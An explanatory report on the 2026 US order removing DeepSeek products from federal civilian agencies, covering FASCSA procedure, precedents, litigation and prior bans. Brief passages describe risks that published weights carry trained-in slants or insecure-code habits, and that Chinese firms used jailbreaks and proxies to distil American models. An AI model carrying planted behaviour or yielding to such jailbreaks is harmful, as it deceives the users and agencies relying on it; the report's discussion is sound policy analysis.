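# The US ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies and China's response, 2026

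## DeepSeek and the events in outline

In an order dated 24 July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, and to remove them from their computer systems. The department made the order public on 19 October, and China's Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry objected the next day. Private businesses and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek, The Korea Times noted in *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order also covers products that other companies have developed with DeepSeek's technology. Because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and build on them, this part of the order may matter more than the ban on DeepSeek's own app.

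### The company

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, 2026). DeepSeek took no outside investment for about three years, so older accounts describe it as High-Flyer's company. That description became outdated in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised around 50 billion yuan. Liang personally put in about 20 billion of it, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

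A second, larger funding round appeared in Chinese company registers in November. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, the new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a single partnership, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan (US$91.7 billion). The largest contributors are the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, followed by the state-owned telephone operator China Mobile and an arm of Citic Securities. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, worked out from the register that the managing partner is a firm in which Liang holds 99%. One estimate, in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), puts Liang's direct and indirect stake in DeepSeek at about 67.42%.

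刘 cites press reports that Chinese state-owned capital supplied 27% of the second round. That would come to a little under 5% of the company, which is far from control. Ownership is a side issue in the American argument, which would apply equally to a company with no state shareholder. Homeland Security's stated worry is that DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where the authorities could access a private company's infrastructure and sensitive American data, as ABC News reported in *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026).

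### From R1 to V4.1

Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before it released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out long intermediate working before it gives an answer. On mathematics and programming tests it came close to o1, then OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model, and DeepSeek let anyone download it for free. R1's apparent low cost drew as much attention as its performance. In its technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, DeepSeek had priced the final training run at about $5.6 million in rented chip time. That figure left out earlier research and trial runs, which many people overlooked. Within a week DeepSeek's app topped Apple's chart of free apps in the United States. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as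 many expensive chips as they had assumed.

By late 2026 R1 was several generations old. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), which runs to 13 November, shows two main models available to programmers. V4 Pro left its preview stage on 13 August, and DeepSeek kept offering it after 14 September because customers asked for it. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, the smallest model in a new family, on 10 September. It can read images as well as text.

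On 17 October DeepSeek replaced V4.1 Flash with an improved version, V4.1-Flash-1017. The company reported that the model's score rose from 36.8 to 42.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and from 31.2 to 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. On X, DeepSeek advertised "faster task completion, and shorter outputs" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner*, 2026).

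The ban became public two days later, and Chen (2026) pointed out how close together the two events fell in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*. The order is 85 days older than the model, so it would be a mistake to read one event as the cause of the other. Both of the main models now on sale reached their present form after 24 July, but the order still covers them because Homeland Security banned the products of DeepSeek and its affiliates rather than specific model versions.

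### Three ways to use a DeepSeek model

Suppose a Treasury official attaches a draft contract and asks the model for a one-page summary. Where the contract is sent depends on how the official, or the maker of the software the official uses, has chosen to access the model.

#### DeepSeek's hosted service

A hosted service is an app or a programming interface that the developer runs on its own servers. If the official uses DeepSeek's app or website, the contract is sent to DeepSeek's servers in China. Software there extracts the text, passes it to the model with the request, and sends back the summary. DeepSeek has received the whole contract, and what happens to it depends on the company's practices and on Chinese law.

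Programmers can get the same result through DeepSeek's programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. This makes the hosted service harder to spot, because an American software firm can put its own name and screens in front of the API. The official would send the contract to the American firm, which would forward it to DeepSeek, and the official might see no sign of this on the screen. DeepSeek caters for such firms. It advises anyone offering a service to the public to switch on a safety check, in which DeepSeek reviews the model's inputs and outputs.

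Since the autumn, DeepSeek's API has offered web search, page fetching, text recognition in images and speech tools as separate services alongside its language models. A product could therefore run on an American model and still send a scanned contract to DeepSeek to extract the text.

#### Open weights on someone else's machines

Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model turns input into output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. DeepSeek publishes weights for its models, so companies other than DeepSeek can run them.

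An American cloud provider may run the model. Nvidia, for instance, offers a trial service with the 31 July version of V4 Flash. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* includes Nvidia's terms of service and a notice that Nvidia neither owns nor developed the model. If the official's software uses such a provider, the contract goes only to the provider's servers, not to DeepSeek.

The agency may also run the model itself, so that the contract can stay in the building. vLLM, a free program for running language models on a server, comes with instructions for DeepSeek's models. The sample code in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* specifies V4.1-Flash-1017, the version DeepSeek released two days before the ban became public, so that version can also run outside DeepSeek's control. The V4 Flash version that Nvidia offers has 304 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill about 304 gigabytes of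 memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. The model uses only some of its parameters for any given piece of text, which saves computation, but the machine still has to store them all. In practice, most users of the open weights will rent from a cloud company.

DeepSeek controls the model used in its hosted service, as well as receiving users' data. When it released V4.1 Flash in September, it retired V4 Flash from the service and redirected requests made under the old name to the new model, so customers were moved to a different model without changing anything themselves. DeepSeek cannot replace a downloaded copy, switch it off, or read what users type into it.

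DeepSeek can shape the weights before it publishes them. A habit trained into the model, such as a slanted answer about Chinese politics or a tendency to write insecure code, will still be there when the model runs on a server in Virginia. Moving the weights to American servers addresses the worry about who sees a contract given to the model to summarize, but not what the model might write in the summary.

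#### Models derived from DeepSeek's

A developer can also use DeepSeek's work to make another model, and there are two quite different ways of going about it.

Further training, often called fine-tuning, adjusts the downloaded weights using new examples. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to remove its refusals and evasions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. The resulting model had a new name and behaved differently, but it kept R1's architecture and most of what R1 had learned.

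Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another model. The developer has the stronger model (the "teacher") answer a large number of questions, then trains a second model (the "student") to produce similar answers. This does not require copying any of the teacher's weights. The best-known case is from January 2025, when DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and the American company Meta's Llama family. A distilled Llama is Meta's model with weights that DeepSeek adjusted to make its answers more like R1's.

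With either kind of derived model, the official's contract goes to whoever runs it, possibly an American company or the agency itself, and DeepSeek does not see the contract. If the developer bought the teacher model's answers through DeepSeek's API, DeepSeek will have seen the training questions, which were written long before the official opened the contract.

Distilled models are the hardest case for anyone applying the ban. Homeland Security's order extended the ban to third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase the department did not define. A Llama model distilled from R1 might contain no DeepSeek code and send DeepSeek no data, even though much of its ability came from R1. American officials also accuse DeepSeek of having distilled American models. Beijing has dismissed the charge, ABC News reported.

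### The agencies and who oversees their security

Federal civilian agencies are the bodies of the US executive branch outside the military and the intelligence community. There are about a hundred of them, from the Treasury and the State Department to small commissions. They do not include Congress, the federal courts or state governments.

The head of each agency is responsible for the security of its systems, within limits that others set. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, makes the general policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, writes the technical standards. Homeland Security makes sure the agencies carry out the policy, mainly through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and can issue directives that they must obey. CISA also decides on requests for exceptions to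 the DeepSeek order.

The order follows the same lines of authority. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued it and sent a copy to Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, as Bot Mutiny reported in *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order excludes the agencies' national security systems, which include classified networks. It therefore covers the State Department's everyday office computers but not its classified network. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies manage their own systems.

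### Timeline

Homeland Security released the order 87 days after the date on it. The American accusations of distillation and a visit to Washington by China's president, Xi Jinping, came in between, so the public learned of the order only after these events. All dates are in 2026.

- 24 July: date on the order, which took effect on issuance.
- 8 September: US security agencies issue an advisory accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation.
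- Late September: Xi visits Washington.
- 19 October: Homeland Security files the notice containing the order, and the text becomes public (EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) gives the filing date).
- 20 October: the notice appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal; China's Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry object.
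- Mid-November: President Donald Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit.
- Late November: reports, as yet unconfirmed, place a Chinese threat of "necessary measures" here.

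## How US law removes a supplier, from Kaspersky to Acronis

Homeland Security issued the DeepSeek order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Congress passed that law after a long effort to get Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus program, off government computers.

### The Kaspersky directive

Kaspersky Lab is a Moscow company best known for its antivirus software. An antivirus program has to read nearly every file on a computer. It also runs with more privileges than most users have and regularly exchanges data with its maker's servers, so a spy who controlled it could do a great deal of damage.

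On 13 September 2017 Homeland Security issued a binding operational directive that gave federal civilian agencies 30 days to identify any Kaspersky products they were running and 60 days to plan their removal. After 90 days the agencies had to start removing them, unless the department told them otherwise. Homeland Security cited ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let the intelligence services demand the company's help. Its case did not depend on proof that Kaspersky had already handed over anyone's files. The department now makes much the same argument about DeepSeek.

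Homeland Security issued the directive under a 2014 law on the security of agencies' computer systems. That law did not govern purchasing, and it gave the department no authority over the systems of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Congress covered the rest of the government in the annual defense bill of December 2017, which named Kaspersky and banned its products from every federal agency as of 1 October 2018. Kaspersky sued over both measures, arguing among other things that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the company on 30 November 2018, holding that Congress had acted to protect federal systems and not to punish Kaspersky.

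President Trump signed FASCSA three weeks later, on 21 December. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the law back to the Kaspersky directive. Executive branch officials had backed the bill because they wanted agencies to coordinate better and share more information about risky suppliers. The law also gave them a procedure they could use against any supplier, so that Congress would not have to write a new law each time.

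One procurement rule still covers Kaspersky specifically, and another covers products subject to FASCSA orders. The General Services Administration (GSA) automatically hides products covered by either rule in its online store for federal buyers. FASCSA does not restrict what private customers buy for their own use. The US Commerce Department used a different legal power when it banned sales of Kaspersky software to Americans in 2024.

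### From referral to order

A FASCSA case begins when someone reports a supplier to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, the interagency body that reviews suppliers. Any part of the government can do so, including the Council's own members, and an agency must report a substantial risk if it has reasonable grounds to think one exists. Private companies and individuals may also submit information. The supplier does not need a government contract, because the Council's regulations, as reproduced in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), say a "source" can be a potential supplier "at any tier". DeepSeek would therefore qualify even if it had never sold anything directly to an agency, as long as an agency's contractor might use its models.

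A senior official from the Office of Management and Budget chairs the Council. According to the 2021 rule in the Federal Register, the other members come from the General Services Administration, Homeland Security, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Justice, Defense and Commerce Departments. The Council considers factors such as how much data a product can access, how secure its components are and how much influence a foreign government has over the supplier.

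The Council can recommend exclusion, removal or both, but it cannot impose a ban itself. Under section 1323 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, its recommendation must identify the supplier or products, define the scope of the proposed order and summarize any risk assessment behind it. The recommendation must also discuss the less intrusive measures the Council considered and explain why they were not reasonably available. For DeepSeek, one obvious option would have been to ban the hosted service but let agencies run the open weights on American machines. If the Council considered this, the recommendation should explain why it was rejected. Homeland Security issued the order after reviewing the recommendation "and affiliated evidence", according to the notice that Bot Mutiny quoted.

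Next, the Council must notify the supplier. The notice has to set out the criteria the Council used and, as far as national security and law enforcement interests allow, the information behind the recommendation. The supplier has 30 days from receiving the notice to submit information and arguments against the recommendation. The Council can also, if it thinks this is practicable, describe changes the supplier could make that might lead it to withdraw the recommendation. The notice stays confidential until an official has issued an order and notified the supplier.

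Under these rules, if the government allowed the full 30 days before issuing the order on 24 July 2026, DeepSeek must have received the Council's notice by about 24 June. The public would not have known about the notice at the time.

The recommendation and any reply then go to three officials, each of whom can issue exclusion and removal orders for a different part of the government:

| Official | Systems and agencies |
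|---|---|
| Secretary of Homeland Security | Civilian agencies, except where one of the other two officials has authority |
| Secretary of Defense | The Defense Department, and national security systems in any agency except those holding sensitive compartmented information |
| Director of National Intelligence | The intelligence agencies, and systems holding sensitive compartmented information (intelligence material that requires special access) |

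Within the State Department, for example, three officials hold these powers over different systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security can order a supplier's products off everyday office computers. The Secretary of Defense decides for most classified systems, and the Director of National Intelligence decides for the department's intelligence bureau. Removing a supplier from the whole department could therefore take three orders. If the three officials together exclude a supplier from the entire government, the General Services Administration and other agencies that run shared contracts must remove the supplier from those contracts.

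The officials may also decide against issuing an order, and the law sets no deadline. They can delegate the decision only to very senior subordinates, although the Secretary of Defense may also let the head of US Cyber Command issue removal orders. They may not base an order "solely on the fact of foreign ownership" if the supplier is otherwise qualified for government contracts. An order against DeepSeek therefore needs a reason beyond its Chinese ownership, which could be that its servers are in China and subject to the laws that apply there.

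Once an official issues an order, agencies must comply. The official must notify the supplier, the relevant committees and leaders in Congress, and the agency that handles the Council's information-sharing, but FASCSA does not require the official to publish the order. The supplier, a few members of Congress and the agencies carrying out the order could know of it for months before the public did.

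The issuing official must review each order at least once a year and can rescind it. The first review of the DeepSeek order is due by 24 July 2027. The procedure was originally set to expire after five years, according to Inside Government Contracts (2019), but Congress has since extended it to 31 December 2033.

### The Acronis order

The first publicly known use of these powers came more than six years later, when the Director of National Intelligence issued an order against Acronis AG, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. Backup software has to copy the files it protects, so, like an antivirus program, it needs access to nearly everything on a machine. The order took effect in July 2025 and became public in September on SAM.gov, the website where the government registers its contractors.

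The Director's order covered only intelligence agencies and systems that hold sensitive compartmented information, so an ordinary Treasury office could keep backing up its files with Acronis. The DeepSeek order has almost the opposite scope and affects far more offices. Its third-party clause makes it harder to tell which software the order covers. Neither order is a government-wide ban.

The Acronis order was published roughly two months after it took effect, compared with 87 days for DeepSeek. Two cases are too few to establish a normal delay, but they show that the long delay over DeepSeek was not unique. It would be risky to infer from the delay alone that Washington held back the announcement for diplomatic reasons, even though Xi's visit fell within those 87 days.

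Agencies can start removing a product as soon as they receive an order, but a software company that sells to them may keep offering it in good faith until the order is public. The Federal Register printed the signed text of the DeepSeek order as an appendix to the notice, so companies could read the exact wording.

### Going to court

A supplier can challenge an order by petitioning the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of being notified. Section 1327 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code bars challenges in any other court, except on appeal to the Supreme Court, and rules out the protests that losing bidders can normally file with the Government Accountability Office. The D.C. Circuit can strike down an order that is arbitrary or unconstitutional, exceeds the official's authority, lacks substantial support in the evidence, or breaks the required procedure.

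The supplier may have to argue without seeing much of that evidence. The government gives classified material and information from foreign intelligence surveillance to the judges alone, and the court may never release it to the supplier. The regulations also limit the record to listed documents from the earlier procedure, including the Council's recommendation and anything the supplier sent in reply, according to the text on FindLaw. A supplier that doesn't reply to the Council's notice within the 30 days allowed will therefore have little evidence of its own on file when it gets to court.

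The best guide to how the judges might treat such a petition is the D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September 2026 against an American company, Anthropic, in a dispute with the Defense Department. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

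Hegseth used section 4713, a different part of FASCSA from the one behind the DeepSeek order. It lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchasing without going through the Council. Under the provision's text in the U.S. Code, the agency's chief acquisition and information officers make a joint recommendation, and the supplier normally gets 30 days to answer, as it would under section 1323. In an urgent case, the agency head can act first and notify the supplier afterwards.

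The main legal argument was over what counts as a "supply chain risk". Section 4713 defines it as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product, to spy on, deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. Anthropic argued that the definition required ill intent because Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. Two of the three judges disagreed, taking "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, for good reasons or bad. They wrote that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

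In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's decision. Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as a defense against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce contract terms that the department considered unreasonable.

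The text gives some support to both readings. "Maliciously" modifies only one of the verbs, which supports the majority, but "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, which supports Henderson. Critics have mostly sided with Henderson. CCIA, a technology industry association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, called the ruling a "troubling precedent". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the court had relied on a dictionary for key parts of the decision when Congress's own words indicated a narrower purpose. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* warned that contractors might become more careful about publicly airing disputes with the department.

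The definition would also apply in a DeepSeek case, because the part of FASCSA that governs the Council's procedure takes its definition of "supply chain risk" from section 4713. A later three-judge D.C. Circuit panel would have to follow the ruling unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturned it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

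### What DeepSeek could argue

A narrower definition probably wouldn't help DeepSeek's hosted service much. If Chinese intelligence officers used the company's servers to read American government documents, that would be the kind of hostile act Henderson thought the law was for.

The definition matters more for a copy of DeepSeek's weights running on an American server, where the government would have to rely on the risk of slanted answers or insecure code. On Henderson's reading, the government would probably need to show a risk that DeepSeek had planted them to deceive or sabotage. On the majority's reading, DeepSeek's motive would not matter, so even a slant trained into the model simply to comply with Chinese censorship rules might count as manipulation.

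DeepSeek may do better with arguments specific to section 1323. It could claim that the order rests on foreign ownership alone, although the government's concern about data on Chinese servers is a strong answer. It could also challenge the procedure. Section 1323 has no emergency exception like the one in section 4713, so the Council had to notify DeepSeek of its recommendation and give it time to answer before Homeland Security acted. It would be a serious defect if the Council failed to do so or skipped the required discussion of less intrusive measures.

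Constitutional arguments look weaker. Anthropic lost on due process because the court found that the department had notified it promptly and given it a fair chance to respond. It lost on free speech because the judges thought the exclusion was about a contract term, not the company's views on AI regulation. As a foreign company, DeepSeek would also face the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

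Anthropic won a parallel case in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin found that the department had unlawfully retaliated against the company. But that case concerned a designation under a separate defense procurement law, and the government told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Lin's ruling would be of little use to DeepSeek, because its dispute with Washington did not begin with a public argument over how the government may use its models.

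American companies that build products on DeepSeek's models could find it harder to bring a court challenge. Only a party that the government has notified of the order may petition, and the law requires notice only to suppliers named in the order. A software company that isn't named might lose its federal customers because of the third-party clause and still have no clear right to sue, since FASCSA also bars lawsuits over the steps agencies take to carry out an order.

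As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether DeepSeek has filed a petition. The deadline is 60 days after Homeland Security notified the company. If that happened on 24 July, the deadline passed on 22 September, almost a month before the public heard of the order. If the Federal Register notice of 20 October was DeepSeek's first notification, it has until 19 December.

A petition would not automatically suspend the ban. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to put its exclusion on hold, and the court refused on 8 April but agreed to speed up the case. The ruling still came 200 days after Anthropic filed. At that pace, a petition filed on 19 December would be decided in early July 2027, about two weeks before Homeland Security's first yearly review of the order is due.

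## Restrictions on DeepSeek before the order

Governments began restricting DeepSeek within days of R1's release in January 2025. When Homeland Security issued its order 18 months later, federal civilian agencies still had no common rule, although Congress had passed rules for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and at least nine states and several foreign governments had their own bans.

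### The first federal bans

The US Navy was the first federal body to restrict DeepSeek, four days after R1 came out, and others followed over the next two months. The details below come mostly from Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. The US Commerce Department's ban became known in March through Fidelity's *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*.

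| Body and date (2025) | What it barred | Reason or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Navy, 24 January | Any use of DeepSeek's models by service members, at work or privately, including downloading them | Security and ethical concerns about the model's "origin and usage" |
| Defense Information Systems Agency, 28 January | Access to DeepSeek over the Pentagon's networks | Reports that staff had used DeepSeek on government devices for about two days |
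| House of Representatives, about 30 January | Installing DeepSeek on House phones, computers and tablets, and any official use | Attackers were using DeepSeek to infect devices with malicious software |
| NASA, 31 January | Using DeepSeek with NASA's data, or on its devices and networks | DeepSeek's servers are outside the United States |
| Bureaus of the US Commerce Department, by March | Using DeepSeek on government-issued equipment | Keeping the department's systems safe |

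The Navy's ban was the broadest because it covered the model as well as the app. Sailors were not supposed to run a downloaded copy, even at home. The Pentagon's network block applied whether or not staff followed instructions, but they could still access copies of the weights at American cloud providers.

Among the early bans, only those by NASA and the US Commerce Department came from federal civilian agencies, though others may have blocked DeepSeek without saying so publicly. The White House confirmed on 28 January that the National Security Council was reviewing DeepSeek's model, but no rule covered all civilian agencies until the Homeland Security order. The early bans restricted what staff could use rather than what agencies could buy, so they did little about American products that used DeepSeek's API in the background.

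### The states

Texas became the first state to restrict DeepSeek on 31 January 2025, when Governor Greg Abbott barred it from state-issued devices. He also barred the social media apps RedNote and Lemon8 and the stock-trading apps Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo. Abbott said the Chinese Communist Party could use "data-harvesting AI and social media apps" to infiltrate critical infrastructure, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Three States Ban DeepSeek Use on State Devices and Networks* (2025).

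New York followed on 10 February, when Governor Kathy Hochul banned the DeepSeek app from state-managed devices and networks, citing foreign surveillance and censorship. The ban covered only the app, although the censorship objection would apply equally to the open weights.

Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia signed a more detailed order the next day. It barred state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek on state-issued devices, and contractors from using it on equipment that the state owns or leases. It also barred everyone from using DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks, including visitors on personal phones. Contractors could still use it for state work on their own computers and networks.

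On 3 March two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, urged 47 governors and the mayor of Washington, D.C., to ban DeepSeek from government devices. They wrote that users were "unknowingly sharing" contracts, documents and financial records with the Chinese Communist Party. The three governors they did not write to were presumably those of Texas, New York and Virginia. Alabama's governor, Kay Ivey, later banned both DeepSeek and Manus, an AI agent with Chinese origins. According to Government Technology, she cited their "affiliation with the Chinese government" and the amount of data they collect.

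At least nine states have restricted DeepSeek on government devices or networks. Besides the four already mentioned, BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* lists Iowa, Tennessee, South Dakota, Arkansas and Georgia. Pennsylvania's state Treasury has its own ban. The total is unconfirmed and probably higher, because StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025) counted only states with publicly announced bans, and a state can block an app on its own devices without announcing it.

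On 26 January 2026, Texas went beyond individual apps when Abbott added more Chinese hardware, software and AI to the state's list of prohibited technologies, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* (2026).

### Two bills that stalled

On 7 February 2025, Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and LaHood, an Illinois Republican, also introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in the House as H.R. 1121. The bill was modeled on the 2022 law that took TikTok off federal devices. They argued that the Chinese government could use DeepSeek's app for surveillance and misinformation, according to ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*. Gottheimer called DeepSeek "a five-alarm national security fire" and claimed to have evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was already using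 it to steal Americans' data.

The Senate version, S. 765, followed on 27 February. Its sponsors were Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, and two Republicans, Jon Husted of Ohio and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) would give the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to write standards requiring executive agencies to remove DeepSeek from their information technology. The standards would have to make exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers. An agency using an exception would have to document how it was limiting the risk.

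S. 765 would have removed less than the Homeland Security order does. It covered "the DeepSeek application" and any successor application or service from High-Flyer or a company that High-Flyer owns. It did not mention downloaded weights or products that other companies build with them. The reference to High-Flyer also fits DeepSeek less well now, because DeepSeek has raised most of its new money from other sources.

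Neither bill has left committee, though both had bipartisan support. The House bill had 17 cosponsors, six of them Republicans, according to its official record. Twenty-one state attorneys general had also urged Congress to act. Congress Docket's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* recorded no action on H.R. 1121 after the day it was introduced, and PolicySoup's *S. 765 (119th) Full Analysis* still listed the Senate bill as in committee in September 2026. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

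Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had proposed a much more drastic measure on 29 January 2025, a bill to separate American and Chinese AI development. According to a legal analysis by Inside Global Tech, the bill could effectively ban DeepSeek's models throughout the United States.

### The law of December 2025

Congress acted against DeepSeek at the end of 2025, but only for defense and intelligence. It used the annual defense bill, as it had against Kaspersky in 2017. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), Public Law 119-60, became law on 18 December and deals with DeepSeek in two places.

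Section 6604, titled "Prohibition on use of DeepSeek on intelligence community systems", is in the act's Division F, also called the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026. Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days, until 16 February 2026, to write standards requiring the app's removal, rather than imposing the ban directly. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

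The standards apply to national security systems operated by an intelligence agency or by anyone else on its behalf, including contractors. Federal law defines these systems by their use in intelligence, military or classified work and excludes routine business applications, so section 6604 would not normally cover an intelligence agency's payroll software. The Director must allow exceptions for research and national security purposes, with rules to limit the risk. Like S. 765, the section targets the DeepSeek "application" and its successors. That wording may not cover a copy of the model's weights on an agency's own server.

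Congress's ban for the Defense Department covers "any artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek developed, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. This includes the model weights, whoever runs them. The ban also covers AI from High-Flyer, from organizations that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, and from those in which it holds at least a 20% stake.

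The Secretary of Defense had 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to order the removal of DeepSeek's technology from the department's systems and devices. Contractors may not use it for work on Defense Department contracts, even on their own machines. This restriction goes further than Virginia's rule, which depends on who owns the equipment or the network. The Secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, security testing, military operations such as counterterrorism, and mission-critical work.

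The automatic ban in Section 1532 covers only DeepSeek and the High-Flyer group. Congress told the Secretary only to "consider" guidance against other AI companies that are based in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or that are on certain US government lists. If the Secretary issues guidance against a company's AI, contractors must stop using it too. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) can mislead on this point because it describes a ban on AI from the four countries.

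The law firm Freshfields compared the provisions with the 2019 defense act's ban on telecommunications equipment from Huawei and other Chinese companies. It warned contractors that they would need to check where an AI system came from and who owned its developer.

### Restrictions abroad

Italy restricted DeepSeek to protect the public's personal data. In late January 2025 its data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante rejected that answer and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. GZERO Media's *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon* called this a nationwide ban, but the order affects only the hosted service, and Italians can still run the open weights.

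South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks, The Korea Times reported. Separately, the country's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app that month, though existing users could keep using it. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data without their consent to companies in China and the United States. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy and gave Korean users a way to refuse such transfers.

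DeepSeek could settle the consumer case by changing how it handled data, but it would find it much harder to satisfy a government that objects to Chinese jurisdiction over the servers. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs made that kind of objection in February 2025, when the government barred public agencies from using DeepSeek. The ministry called DeepSeek "a Chinese product" whose operation involved sending data across borders, according to Introl's *DeepSeek Bans Spread Across Governments as Security Concerns Mount*.

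Australia's ban most resembles the American order. In early February 2025, about two weeks after R1's release, the government told its departments and agencies to remove all DeepSeek products from their devices on security grounds. Corporate bodies such as Australia Post and the ABC, the national broadcaster, were exempt, according to Introl. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) reported that the Czech government banned public bodies from using any of DeepSeek's services in July 2025.

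### The distillation advisory

During 2026 American officials also increasingly accused DeepSeek of copying American models. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agency heads a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he accused actors, mostly based in China, of hiding behind proxy accounts and using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

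On 8 September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI made a much more detailed accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through cloud providers, resellers that hide customers' identities, and gray-market proxies known as "transfer stations".

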